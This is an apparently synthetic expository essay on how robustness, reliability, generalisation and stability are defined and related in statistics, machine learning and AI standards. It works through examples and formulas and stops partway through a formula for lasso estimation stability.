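# How robustness, reliability, generalisation and stability relate: proposals for a common framework

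## What the four terms mean and what they are applied to

Robustness, reliability, generalisation and stability are properties that people look for in statistical conclusions and in systems that make predictions. All four concern something that holds up while something else changes. A conclusion may still hold when the dataset changes slightly, or a medical classifier may still work in a hospital that supplied none of its training images. Statisticians, machine-learning researchers, engineers and philosophers of science all use these words, but in different senses. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) note that three influential textbooks have no index entry for robustness, and that surveys of robustness cover only particular kinds.

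Several authors have tried to bring robustness, reliability, generalisation and stability into one framework. How well that can work depends a good deal on what each term is applied to, and usage is most confused on this point.

### From data to use

Most of this literature is about supervised learning, in which a computer learns to predict a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", from examples that are already labelled. Freiesleben and Grote describe the work as a pipeline. Developers first decide what to predict and from what information, and they choose a loss function, a formula that scores one prediction against the truth. The loss might be the squared difference between the two, or 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Next, they collect data and run a learning algorithm (statisticians say estimator), which is a rule that takes a dataset and returns an output, such as a number,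 a set of coefficients or a fitted model. A fitted model is the particular predictor that the algorithm returns for one dataset. Finally, someone uses the fitted model on cases that may or may not resemble the training data.

Write $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ for the training data, $A$ for the learning algorithm, $A(S)$ for the fitted model and $\ell(f, z)$ for the loss of a model $f$ on a case $z$. Suppose that the cases come independently from one distribution $P$. Two averages then matter:

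$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[\ell(f, z)], \qquad \hat{R}_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f, z_i).$$

The population risk $R(f)$ is the expected loss on a new case from $P$. The empirical risk $\hat{R}_S(f)$ is the average loss on the training data. (Freiesleben and Grote use "empirical risk" for the average loss on held-out test data, which is a different quantity.) Developers can compute the empirical risk, but they want to know the population risk, and the generalisation gap is the difference between them:

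$$R(A(S)) - \hat{R}_S(A(S)).$$

A fitted model generalises in the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) sense when its error on new data from $P$ is low. A small gap between its errors on training data and new data is not enough, because a model that does equally badly on both has no gap.

In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan trace the gap between a function's success rate on its training data and its accuracy on new data to using the same data twice. If someone proposes a function in advance, its success rate on a fresh sample is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, and standard statistics limits the probability that the two differ by much. If the same sample was also used to pick the function, the success rate tends to overestimate its accuracy. One remedy is to hold back a test set and use it only once, though this leaves fewer examples to learn from.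 Another is to limit the capacity of the class of functions that the algorithm searches. Grote and colleagues explain capacity, informally, as how far a small change in the data moves the best-fitting function. For example, moving one point in a scatter plot barely changes the best straight line but may greatly change the best polynomial of degree five. With no limit on capacity, the gap can be very large, and a deep neural network trained on pure noise will fit the noise closely and then fail on new data.

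Described informally, capacity sounds a lot like stability. Learning theorists have proved theorems connecting the two, but the two properties still belong to different things.

### What each property is a property of

In statistics and learning theory, stability is a property of the learning algorithm. Algorithmic stability is how little the algorithm's output changes when its training data change slightly, typically when one example is replaced with another. Worst-case measures use the largest change any replacement could cause, and average-case measures use the mean change over replacements. The concept doesn't apply to a single fitted model, because its training data are already fixed.

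Generalisation is a property of the algorithm and the sample together. Both appear in the formula for the gap, and an algorithm that usually generalises well can still generalise poorly from an unlucky sample. Grote and colleagues point out that the guarantees of learning theory hold before anyone draws the sample. Once drawn, the sample may still be misleading, though a large one is unlikely to be badly misleading.

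Robustness is usually a property of a fitted model, and it means that the model's performance stays within a tolerance over a stated range of changed conditions. Freiesleben and Grote also allow single predictions and explanations of predictions to be robust. The change in conditions that researchers study most is distribution shift, a difference between the distribution that produced the model's training data and the distribution of the data it is used on.

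Reliability is the most loosely defined of the four terms. In general it means being dependable for a purpose, which some authors define as a high share of correct outputs, others as consistency on repetition, and others as a combination of properties. The term is also applied to different things, sometimes within a single paper. Grote and colleagues first equate a model's reliability with its accuracy on data from the training distribution, then ask how it fares under changed conditions. They go on to discuss philosophers who apply the term to processes that produce beliefs, and accounts that also include the people who act on a model's output.

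A case cited by Freiesleben and Grote shows how much it matters what each term is applied to. A model for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, performed as well as certified ophthalmologists during training. In a clinical field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was not ideal. To check stability, the developers would have to replace a few patients in the training data, retrain the model and compare the results. To check i.i.d. generalisation, they would score the model on new photographs taken under the original conditions. The model could have passed both tests and still failed in Thailand, where the problem was robustness. Whether a patient can rely on the screening service also depends on what the staff do with photographs the model cannot grade, which cannot be determined by testing the fitted model alone.

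### Three rules for one probability

An algorithm can have some of these properties but not others, even in a problem small enough to work out by hand. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and we have to estimate that probability from 20 independent outcomes, each recorded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. We could always answer 0.5, take the sample mean (the share of ones), or report only the last outcome. Each of these methods is a learning algorithm in the sense above, because it takes a dataset and returns a number.

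Replacing one outcome with its opposite does not change the constant rule's estimate, because that rule does not use the data. The sample mean changes by 1/20, or 0.05, whichever outcome is replaced. The last-outcome rule's estimate can change from 1 to 0, the largest possible change.

The measure of accuracy here is the mean squared error, which is the squared distance between the estimate and 0.7, averaged over all possible datasets. It equals the square of the rule's bias (how far off the estimate is on average) plus its variance (how much the estimate scatters from one dataset to the next). The constant rule has a bias of −0.2 and no variance, so its error is 0.04. The other two rules have no bias, so their errors equal their variances. The last-outcome rule uses a single outcome, which has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging 20 outcomes divides that variance by 20, so the sample mean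 has an error of 0.0105.

| Rule | Largest change when one outcome is replaced | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Sample mean | 0.05 | 0.0105 |
| Last outcome | 1 | 0.21 |

The perfectly stable rule has almost four times the error of the sample mean, even though its generalisation gap is also zero on average. Still, the table is no argument against stability. The last-outcome rule is as unbiased as the sample mean, but its error is 20 times as large purely because its output varies more.

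Whether the constant rule is more accurate than the sample mean also depends on facts that its stability score does not include. The constant rule would be more accurate with five outcomes or fewer instead of 20. With 20 outcomes, it would be more accurate if the true probability were between about 0.39 and 0.61, so someone who knew that the probability was close to one half would do better to ignore the data.

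The comparison also depends on whether we measure the worst case or the average. In the worst case, flipping one of the 20 outcomes changes the last-outcome rule 20 times as much as the sample mean. If the flipped outcome is chosen at random, the last-outcome rule changes by 1 in one case out of 20 and not at all in the rest, so its average change is 0.05, the same as the sample mean's.

The constant rule can also count as robust without predicting well. If each estimate is treated as a forecast of the next outcome and scored by squared loss, a forecast of 0.5 loses 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so no shift in the event's probability changes its performance. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21 while the true probability is 0.7, and 0.29 if the probability later falls to 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.05, only the forecast of 0.5 counts as robust to that shift, even though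 its expected loss was higher before the shift. Freiesleben and Grote respond to cases of this kind by saying that an analysis of robustness is meaningful only for a model that already predicts well under its training conditions. That seems right as advice, but it is an extra requirement that doesn't follow from the idea of staying within a tolerance.

### Calibration and coverage

Two further properties concern the uncertainty attached to an output. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. The constant rule is poorly calibrated because it always gives 50% to an event that happens 70% of the time. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell a wet day from a dry one, by announcing a 70% chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on 70% of days.

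Coverage is the probability that a prediction interval, or a set of candidate answers, contains the true value. Marginal coverage averages over both training sets and test cases, while training-conditional coverage averages over test cases with the training set fixed. Suppose the last-outcome rule issues a prediction set containing only the last outcome seen. Its training-conditional coverage is 70% if that outcome was a 1 and 30% if it was a 0. Its marginal coverage differs from both because it averages over the two kinds of dataset, giving 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%.

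Calibration and coverage both fall under uncertainty quantification, which attaches probabilities, intervals or sets to outputs to indicate how wrong they may be. Freiesleben and Grote treat this as a complement to robustness, not a kind of robustness. Many others also keep it separate from stability, since estimating a model's errors correctly is different from keeping its outputs from changing.

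### The official definitions

Standards bodies and legislators need words that an auditor can apply, so one might expect more order here. There isn't much.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a reliable item as one that meets its requirements without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions. It then defines "robustness or generalizability" as a single property, which a system has if its performance stays at the same level "under a variety of circumstances". In learning theory terms, this combines low error on more data of the same kind with steady performance on data of a different kind, and the Thai clinics show how much the two can differ. NIST also asks that measures of accuracy demonstrate validity beyond the training conditions. Generalisation is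 therefore included under both accuracy and robustness, which, according to the same passage, can be in tension with each other.

NIST further extends robustness to include limiting harm to people when a system operates in an unexpected setting. This is sensible as policy, but it is a different property from maintaining a level of performance. A vehicle that pulls over and stops when its cameras fog up limits harm by not maintaining its performance. The definitions may change, since NIST has announced a revision on the page for its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The instructions cited there, from the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, concern removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and do not mention these definitions.

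NIST took both definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), a trustworthiness vocabulary published by the two main international standards organisations. The vocabulary lists reliability and robustness as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. It defines reliability twice and robustness once, because it keeps more than one definition of some terms to suit different domains. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the general standard on AI terminology, also puts AI robustness and AI reliability under separate headings. But a third standard, ISO/IEC 25059, makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability, according to the ISO/IEC (2023) guide to formal methods for testing neural networks.

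These arrangements are hard to combine. By the wording NIST quotes, a machine that never fails within a narrow specified range is reliable, even if it breaks down just outside that range and so is not robust. Reliability would then not require robustness beyond the specified conditions. But if robustness is part of reliability, the same machine lacks something that reliability includes. Perhaps the hierarchy in 25059 is only meant to have assessors consider robustness when judging reliability. That would remove the contradiction, but the hierarchy would then give assessors little guidance.

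The definitions also differ in the range of circumstances they cover. A companion document on statistical methods, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated as a draft for comment, defines robustness as maintaining performance under "any circumstances", whereas the vocabulary says "a variety". Taken literally, no system meets the draft's definition, because every model does worse on some distribution. The draft is more practical in its details, where it separates robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a recogniser of the German spoken in Germany, background noise is an in-domain problem, while Austrian German is outside the domain. A change in proportions also counts as out-of-domain. If the intended speakers are half men and half women but the actual speakers are 80% men, measured performance may shift even though every voice is of a familiar kind.

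SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, still gives a 2010 definition of robustness as the degree to which a system "can function correctly" despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. This standard is absolute, whereas the newer wording is relative and requires only that a system maintain its level of performance. A forecast that is always 0.5 does this perfectly but could still fail the 2010 definition.

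"Stability" also has an official meaning, which differs from the statisticians'. The ISO/IEC guide to formal methods defines it as the extent to which a neural network's output stays the same when its inputs change. This definition applies to a network that is already trained and does not involve the training data. One of the guide's examples of a robustness property is that a correctly recognised picture of a car should still be classified as a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. An engineer might prove this for a given picture without knowing what would happen if the developers replaced one training image and retrained the network. Most machine-learning researchers would call the proven property robustness.

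European law does not define the terms, and so avoids the conflict between definitions. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The aai-institute remarks in *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* that the Act leaves these terms without a clear definition. The article does not use the word "reliability", though consistency over a lifetime is close to what NIST means by it. It does describe robustness: systems should be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies, in themselves or in their surroundings, and developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. This applies robustness to yet another thing, the whole system.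 A backup makes the system more robust but leaves the fitted model as fragile as it was, so a system could satisfy the article with a component that fails every robustness test in the machine-learning literature. The article leaves measurement to benchmarks whose development the Commission is to encourage.

### What a common framework would have to supply

Some of this disorder arises because people leave out details when they use these terms. Anyone who applies one of them could state what it applies to, what changes, how much the thing's behaviour may vary in response, and whether the claim concerns the worst case or the average. With these details, stability in the ISO/IEC sense and stability in the statisticians' sense can be seen as properties of the same form, one of a network under changed inputs and the other of an algorithm under changed training data. A framework could limit itself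 to a shared set of definitions into which each field's usage fits.

Definitions of that kind do not establish which properties imply which others. A developer who has measured the stability of a learning algorithm would like to infer something about its generalisation gap, and perhaps about its behaviour in a new clinic, without testing each separately. For that, the framework has to state implications and their assumptions. Unlike definitions, these implications can be false. The three rules already disprove the simplest one, that greater stability brings greater accuracy. Weaker implications may still hold, for instance that stability implies a small gap, or that it implies accuracy among rules that have no bias.

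A framework might offer shared definitions of the four terms, implications between the properties, or both, and a proposal that succeeds at one can fail at the other. Shared definitions could be enough for an auditor comparing two certificates, but a developer who hopes to test for one property and infer another needs the implications.

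## Robustness as a relation between a target and a change

Freiesleben and Grote make the most developed attempt at a shared definition of robustness. They consider three explanations for why machine-learning researchers use the word in so many ways. Researchers may have different purposes. For example, the builder of a self-driving car has to worry about attackers, while an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may not. "Robustness" may also be an umbrella term for phenomena with no common structure. Or it may be a loose term for something that already has a better name, such as generalisation.

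Freiesleben and Grote accept the first explanation and reject the other two. The umbrella view has some support. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) describes different communities' understandings of robustness as ones that "overlap only a little". They range from resisting poisoned training data to maintaining performance in a new population. Freiesleben and Grote respond to this view with a single definition, which they then fit to each variety in turn.

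### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

In everyday speech, robustness belongs to one thing. We call a coffee machine robust without saying what it can withstand, which makes the claim hard to test. Freiesleben and Grote therefore require four details. The target is the thing that should stay stable, and the modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target is robust if no change to the modifier within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance:

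$$d_T\big(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M.$$

Here $T$ is the target, $M$ the modifier, $D_M$ the domain, $\alpha_T$ the tolerance and $d_T$ a measure of distance between two states of the target. The expression $do(M)=m$, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets the modifier to $m$ rather than just observing that it has that value.

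Suppose a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays has a true accuracy of 0.90 at the hospital where its developers trained it, and 0.88, 0.86 and 0.79 at three other hospitals. These accuracies differ from the original by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.11. With a tolerance of 0.05, the model's accuracy is robust over the first two of these hospitals but not over all three. One hospital outside the tolerance is enough to make it not robust, because every condition in the domain counts equally, whereas uncertainty quantification weights conditions by how likely they are.

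The developers could call the model "robust" if they raised the tolerance to 0.11 or dropped the third hospital from the domain. Either change is legitimate as long as they report it. Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice of tolerance and domain to the user, but expect a much tighter tolerance for a clinical model than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

The user also has to choose the distance. If it is the absolute difference in accuracy, an accuracy of 0.96 at a fourth hospital would fall outside the tolerance, even though it is an improvement. Counting only drops in accuracy avoids this.

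### Why they call robustness causal

Freiesleben and Grote adopt the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. A target is therefore robust if it would stay within the tolerance when someone changed the modifier, even if nobody ever makes the change. In *Algorithmic Robustness*, Bjerring (2025) likewise includes both hypothetical and real conditions.

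Suppose the third hospital has both a different scanner and older patients. We would know from the accuracy of 0.79 that the model does worse there, but not which difference is responsible. To claim that the model is not robust to a change of scanner, we would have to change the scanner and keep the patients the same. If accuracy then stayed at 0.90, retraining the model on images from the new scanner would address the wrong problem.

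Knowledge of this kind helps people improve a model, which Freiesleben and Grote distinguish from testing it. In a test, the auditor keeps the fitted model fixed and varies the conditions. To improve robustness, developers fix the conditions they expect and vary their own choices, such as how they train the model or whether they add altered copies of images to the data.

Freiesleben and Grote hold that the relation can be described causally even where it might seem purely mathematical, as when someone changes a few pixels and the network's new output follows by arithmetic. Their reason is that networks run on physical machines, though they grant that a causal description here may mean "taking a sledgehammer to crack a nut". That seems fair, but the causal part of the definition then adds little for altered pixels. It matters far more for hospitals, where several things change at once.

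### Familiar properties in the four slots

The account applies widely because almost anything in the machine-learning pipeline can be a target or a modifier, as long as the modifier comes before the target.

| Property | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. generalisation | The fitted model's error | The sample used to measure it | New samples from the training distribution | Largest acceptable rise in error |
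| Algorithmic stability | The learning algorithm's output | The training data | Datasets that differ from the original in one example | Largest acceptable change in output |
| Adversarial robustness | The fitted model's accuracy | The distribution of inputs in use | Alterations by an attacker that people cannot notice | Largest acceptable drop in accuracy |
| Stability of explanations | An explanation, such as a ranking of the features that mattered most | The input, or the fitted model | Slight noise in an image, or other models that perform equally well | Largest acceptable difference between explanations |

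The row for algorithmic stability extends the scheme slightly, though Freiesleben and Grote do allow alternative splits of the data as a domain. The row for i.i.d. generalisation fits less well. The formula covers *every* state in the domain, but some possible samples are so unrepresentative that a good model does badly on them. To fit learning theory, "every" has to become "nearly every", and for average-case stability it has to become "on average". The tolerance also limits only the change in error, not its level.

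Naming the target matters even within one model. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) examines concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict a label from those concepts. On a collection of bird photographs, noise changed the predicted label in 46.6% of cases. On another image collection, RIVAL-10, noise of the same size changed some predicted concepts but no labels. Someone who used only this second model's labels could call it robust to the noise, but someone who relied on its concepts to explain those labels could not.

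Robustness is also not always good. Saliency maps are pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's prediction. Freiesleben and Grote cite work in which these maps changed greatly under slight noise, which is a defect. They also cite a study in which the maps were robust to changes in the model. This is arguably worse, since an explanation that stays the same when the model changes can't contain much information about the model.

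### One result from many models, or one model in many conditions

Freiesleben and Grote trace the discussion of robustness in philosophy of science to the biologist Richard Levins in 1966. Philosophers in this literature mostly studied the robustness of results. William Wimsatt and Jonah Schupbach describe robustness analysis as a family of techniques for finding out whether a phenomenon persists when scientists detect it by different means. If it does, some rival explanations become less plausible, such as that a single instrument or convenient assumption produced it.

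Michael Weisberg describes the procedure for mathematical models. Scientists collect a diverse group of models that predict the same result and look for a structure that the models share. They then interpret that structure as a claim about causes in the world, and state that, other things being equal, the result will follow if the structure is present. In climate science, for example, many models include warming by greenhouse gases, and Elisabeth Lloyd takes this as support for the claim that greenhouse gases cause warming in the real world.

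In this kind of analysis, the target is a result and the modifier is the model that produces it. Freiesleben and Grote note that several philosophers had this modifier in mind without naming it. In machine learning, researchers usually hold one model fixed and test it on many kinds of data. They care first about prediction, and they often cannot understand a neural network's workings well enough to find a structure it shares with other networks. When they have several good models, they tend to combine them into an ensemble to improve predictions.

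The two procedures support different conclusions. Agreement among ten models that a patient has pneumonia is evidence about the patient, whereas one model keeping its accuracy at ten hospitals is evidence about the model. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the models share a source of error. For instance, the ten models might agree because they were all developed on data in which doctors had written notes on the X-rays of sick patients. Schupbach argues that no existing formal account of diversity among sources of evidence is satisfactory.

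The choice of domain also causes disagreement in the social sciences. In a 2025 exchange, Auspurg argued that results become more reliable when researchers consider only a smaller set of "justified" models. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, answered that researchers disagree about which models are justified, and that a widely used model Auspurg favours can increase bias. Both sides could accept Freiesleben and Grote's definition and still disagree about whether a result is robust, because they would specify the domain differently.

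### Why robustness is not just extrapolation or generalisation

The four slots would be unnecessary if robustness were only another name for an established concept such as extrapolation, but extrapolation is at most one kind of robustness. Extrapolation means predicting for cases outside the region that the training data cover, although researchers disagree about how to draw that region's boundary. Freiesleben and Grote argue that extrapolation assumes that the relation between the features and the label stays the same. Robustness has no such restriction. Suppose a model learned in 2020 to predict COVID-19 from symptoms such as a dry cough and a loss of smell. By the end of 2022 these symptoms were less common among people infected with newer variants, so the same symptoms could call for a different prediction. The model could therefore fail on a patient in 2022 who lies well inside the region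 of the training data.

I.i.d. generalisation is simpler because the environment does not change. The X-ray model generalises well to new patients at its home hospital, where its accuracy is 0.90, but this does not guarantee that it will perform well at the third hospital. Robustness *to distribution shift* is therefore something more than i.i.d. generalisation. I.i.d. generalisation can still fit within the general scheme, and Freiesleben and Grote themselves describe one failure to generalise as performance that is not robust to how the test data were sampled.

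Out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning good performance on data from a different distribution, is a more serious alternative to robustness. Freiesleben and Grote prefer their own concept of robustness for three reasons. First, researchers who speak of out-of-distribution generalisation often do not say which distribution they mean or how large a drop in performance they would accept. Second, the term covers only performance, not explanations or single predictions. Third, it is not a causal concept, so it offers less guidance on how to improve a model.

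The first reason is not very strong, because adding the missing details to a claim about out-of-distribution generalisation would make it hard to tell apart from a claim about robust performance. The second is better, because adding detail to a claim about accuracy cannot make it a claim about explanations.

### A classifier that ignores the X-ray

Freiesleben and Grote also claim that i.i.d. generalisation is necessary for robustness, though not sufficient. Taken literally, the claim of necessity is false. A counterexample, similar to the forecast that is always 0.5, is a classifier that answers "no pneumonia" for every X-ray. If half the patients at each hospital have the disease, its accuracy is 0.50 everywhere, so the distance is always zero and it satisfies the formula at any tolerance. But it is wrong about half of all new patients at its home hospital.

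Their own text contains a partial reply, which is that if no intervention on the modifier ever changes the target, the modifier is not a cause of the target and robustness is trivial. This works when the target is the classifier's predictions, which the image never affects, but not when the target is accuracy. At a hospital where 80% of the patients have pneumonia, the classifier's accuracy would be 0.20, so the choice of hospital does affect accuracy. Across hospitals where between 45% and 55% of patients have the disease, accuracy is robust with a tolerance of 0.05, and this robustness is not trivial. The reply also doesn't cover a model that makes slight use of the image and is right 55% of the time at every hospital.

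A better reply is to read "necessary" as a condition on when it is worth asking about robustness, in line with their advice to analyse robustness only in models that already predict well. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) build this condition into their procedure for assessing robustness under the EU's AI Act. The assessor starts with a trained and tested system whose performance under standard conditions is known, and sets the permitted deviation from that baseline.

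Another solution is to require a minimum accuracy of, say, 0.85 at every hospital. The X-ray model would then pass and fail at the same hospitals as before, and the constant classifier would fail everywhere. But one could no longer tell from a failing score whether the model was bad to begin with or became worse when it moved.

Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, take the opposite course and accept the awkward case. Their first postulate is that robustness is independent of accuracy, and they say outright that a constant classifier is always maximally robust. For each input $x$, they specify a probability distribution $Q(\cdot \mid x)$ over altered versions of it. The basic robustness of a classifier $f$ at $x$ is the probability that an altered version receives the same label as the original:

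$$\rho(x) = Q\big(\{x' : f(x') = f(x)\} \mid x\big).$$

This definition does not use the correct label. To score the whole classifier, one can average $\rho(x)$ over the inputs, weighting common inputs more heavily. One can also count an input only if its predicted label stays the same with probability 1, which suits guarantees against attackers. The framework therefore allows both average-case and near-worst-case measures, whereas Freiesleben and Grote's formula uses only "for all".

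Keeping accuracy out of the definition allows Tibo and colleagues to prove something about how the two are related. Let the classifier have accuracy $\alpha$ on the original data. Suppose that alterations change the correct label with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and change the classifier's answer with probability $\delta$. Its accuracy on the altered data is then at least

$$\alpha - \varepsilon - \delta.$$

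The bound holds because, if the classifier was right about the original and neither the correct label nor the classifier's answer has changed, it is right about the altered version too. The chance that at least one of these three conditions fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. For example, with $\alpha = 0.90$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.04$, accuracy on the altered data is at least 0.85.

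Tibo and colleagues call the result trivial, but it clears up the dispute about whether robustness requires good generalisation. For the constant classifier, $\delta$ is zero, so the result guarantees an accuracy of at least $0.50 - \varepsilon$, which is useless. Robustness carries over whatever accuracy the model already had. It is valuable only if the model generalises well on the original distribution, but a definition of robustness can leave that condition out.

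This framework is much narrower than Freiesleben and Grote's. It applies to classifiers and works best when each new input is an altered copy of an old one, such as the same scan with more noise. Scans from a hospital with different patients do not fit that description, because they are not altered copies of the original patients' scans. Researchers also do not agree that accuracy is the right thing to track under such shifts. Buhmann (2025) argues that measuring robustness through accuracy lacks a theoretical justification, and proposes a different measure.

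### Does anything follow from the definition?

The most damaging objection to Freiesleben and Grote's account is that it classifies properties without connecting them. A few things do follow from the formula: a model that is robust over a domain is robust over any part of it, and if accuracy at every hospital is within 0.05 of accuracy at home, no two hospitals can differ in accuracy by more than 0.10. But a developer can't use the formula to infer one property in the table from another. For example, if a learning algorithm is stable, the developer can't infer from the four slots whether the fitted model can resist an attacker.

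Experiments suggest that this gap matters even between changes to a single system, so a robustness score for one modifier is a poor substitute for testing another. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) is a benchmark for models that control robots using camera images and instructions in ordinary language. It applies 22 kinds of disturbance and gives each model a robustness score relative to its own performance. Averaged over the models, the score was 73.8% for changes to the environment but 54.0% for disturbances to the robot's sense of its own position and movement. The weakest point also varied by model, with UniVLA scoring lowest when the disturbance affected vision (39.5%) and AVA-VLA when it affected the sense of position (41.9%).

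The objection has had a mixed reception in later work. Tamponi and colleagues adopt the relational view and divide it into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", but they find abstract definitions of robustness too vague to apply, because the assessor has to know what the system is for. In a filter that selects videos for children, letting a harmful video through is much worse than blocking a harmless one, so the target should be the share of selected videos that are safe. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alarms. Tamponi and colleagues want domain-specific standards to settle such choices, so in effect they accept the four slots as a good list of questions but leave the answers to those standards.

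Grote and Huang, in *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*, say that a unifying concept should prevent false disagreements, in which one team calls a model robust and another denies it because they mean different things. The account does this well, as the three hospitals illustrate. Grote and Huang also say that unified concepts make general theories possible. For example, because researchers have a general concept of a loss function, they can study algorithms that find the best parameters for any loss with certain mathematical properties. The account has achieved less by this more demanding standard, which Grote, a co-author of both papers, helped to set.

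Giving the slots more mathematical structure makes general results possible. In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), "tolerance" is slack in the set of perturbations, for users who are unsure exactly which ones they need to withstand, whereas Freiesleben and Grote use the word for slack in the target. The paper proves that learning to resist an attacker is easier if the attacker cannot place altered inputs with perfect precision.

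In *Robust Classification in ML*, Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026) construct a logic of robustness with a complete set of axioms. They call a classification robust at a point if it holds for all inputs close enough to that point, that is, throughout some open neighbourhood of it. Some inferences are valid for every classifier. For example, if an image is robustly classified as an animal and robustly classified as striped, it is robustly classified as both. If a classification is robust at a point, it is also robust at all points close enough to that point.

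The second inference depends on letting the neighbourhood be as small as necessary. Safety tests usually require instead that the label stay the same under every change up to a fixed size. An image may barely pass such a test while a slightly altered copy fails, because the copy lies closer to the boundary where the label changes. The four slots fit both versions of robustness equally well, but the inference is valid for only the first.

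## Stability of estimates as the basis of reliable conclusions

Statisticians who write about stability usually start from a conclusion, such as an estimated average or a list of the factors that influence an outcome. They say it deserves trust only if it still holds after reasonable changes to the data and method. Yu (2013), in *Stability*, argues for this with a brain-imaging experiment. The experimenter makes a judgement call about whether to scan a volunteer for two hours or ten minutes less, so a finding that disappears without the last ten minutes of data is a poor basis for a claim about the brain.

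Stability can only be one requirement among several, as the rule that always answers 0.5 showed.

### The mean and the median of five numbers

The idea has a long history in robust statistics, which Peter Huber and Frank Hampel did much to found in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers in this field study how an estimate changes when some of the data are bad or the true distribution differs slightly from the assumed one, using tools such as the breakdown point and the influence function.

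The numbers 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 have a mean and a median of 5. If someone types 800 instead of 8, the mean rises to 163.4 and the median stays at 5.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that one would have to replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of five numbers it is one fifth, because replacing one number is enough. For the median it is three fifths, because if only two numbers are replaced, the median still lies between the smallest and largest of the other three. As the sample grows, the breakdown point of the mean approaches zero and that of the median approaches one half.

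The influence function describes the effect of a very small amount of contamination. Let $T(F)$ be the estimate for a distribution $F$, and let $\Delta_x$ be the distribution that always gives the value $x$. The influence of contamination at $x$ is

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon \Delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the mean this equals $x$ minus the mean, which can be arbitrarily large, while for the median it never exceeds a fixed size, however extreme $x$ is. Adding a sixth number $x$ to the original five gives roughly the same result. The mean moves by $(x-5)/6$ and the median by at most 0.5. Dividing these changes by the new number's share of the data, 1/6, gives $x - 5$ for the mean and a value between −3 and 3 for the median.

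A bounded influence can still be large. If the data are instead 1, 2, 5, 90 and 91, adding another 91, an ordinary value for these data, moves the median from 5 to 47.5 but the mean only from 37.8 to about 46.7. The median is sensitive here because there are no values between 5 and 90. So even for these two simple estimators, we can't say which is more stable without specifying what might change.

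Yu quotes Hampel and three co-authors, who wrote in 1986 that "robustness theories can be viewed as stability theories of statistical inference". In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is an estimate and the modifier is the data or the distribution behind them. Robustness in this tradition is therefore a property of an estimator, and it is much closer to algorithmic stability than to a fitted model's robustness in a new hospital.

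### Stable enough to interpret

Yu defines statistical stability relative to a perturbation and an aim, such as estimating a quantity or predicting new cases. The perturbation might be dropping a few observations, resampling the data with replacement (the bootstrap), or changing the assumed model. When observations are exchangeable, statisticians mostly agree that dropping or resampling them is appropriate. Dependent observations, such as successive measurements in a time series, need more care, for instance resampling in blocks.

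The aim of an analysis matters because the same analysis can be stable for prediction but unstable for interpretation. Yu and a neuroscience laboratory at Berkeley recorded brain activity while people watched film clips. For each voxel, a cube of brain about a millimetre across, they wanted to know which visual features drive the signal. They used the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and sets most of them to zero. The features with non-zero coefficients are the candidates.

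Researchers usually use cross-validation to choose how large the lasso's coefficients may be in total. They fit the model repeatedly, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and keep the limit that gives the best predictions for the part left out. This works well for prediction, but when features are correlated, the lasso may select one feature in one subsample and its near-duplicate in the next. The two selections predict about equally well but suggest different accounts of what the voxel responds to.

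Lim and Yu's remedy is a measure called estimation stability. Split the $n$ observations into $V$ blocks and fit the lasso $V$ times, leaving out a different block each time. Let $\tau$ be the total absolute size of the coefficients, $\hat\beta_v(\tau)$ the coefficients from fit $v$, and $X$ the table of feature values. Then $X\hat\beta_v(\tau)$ lists that fit's predictions, and $\hat m(\tau)$ is the average of these lists over all $V$ fits. The measure is

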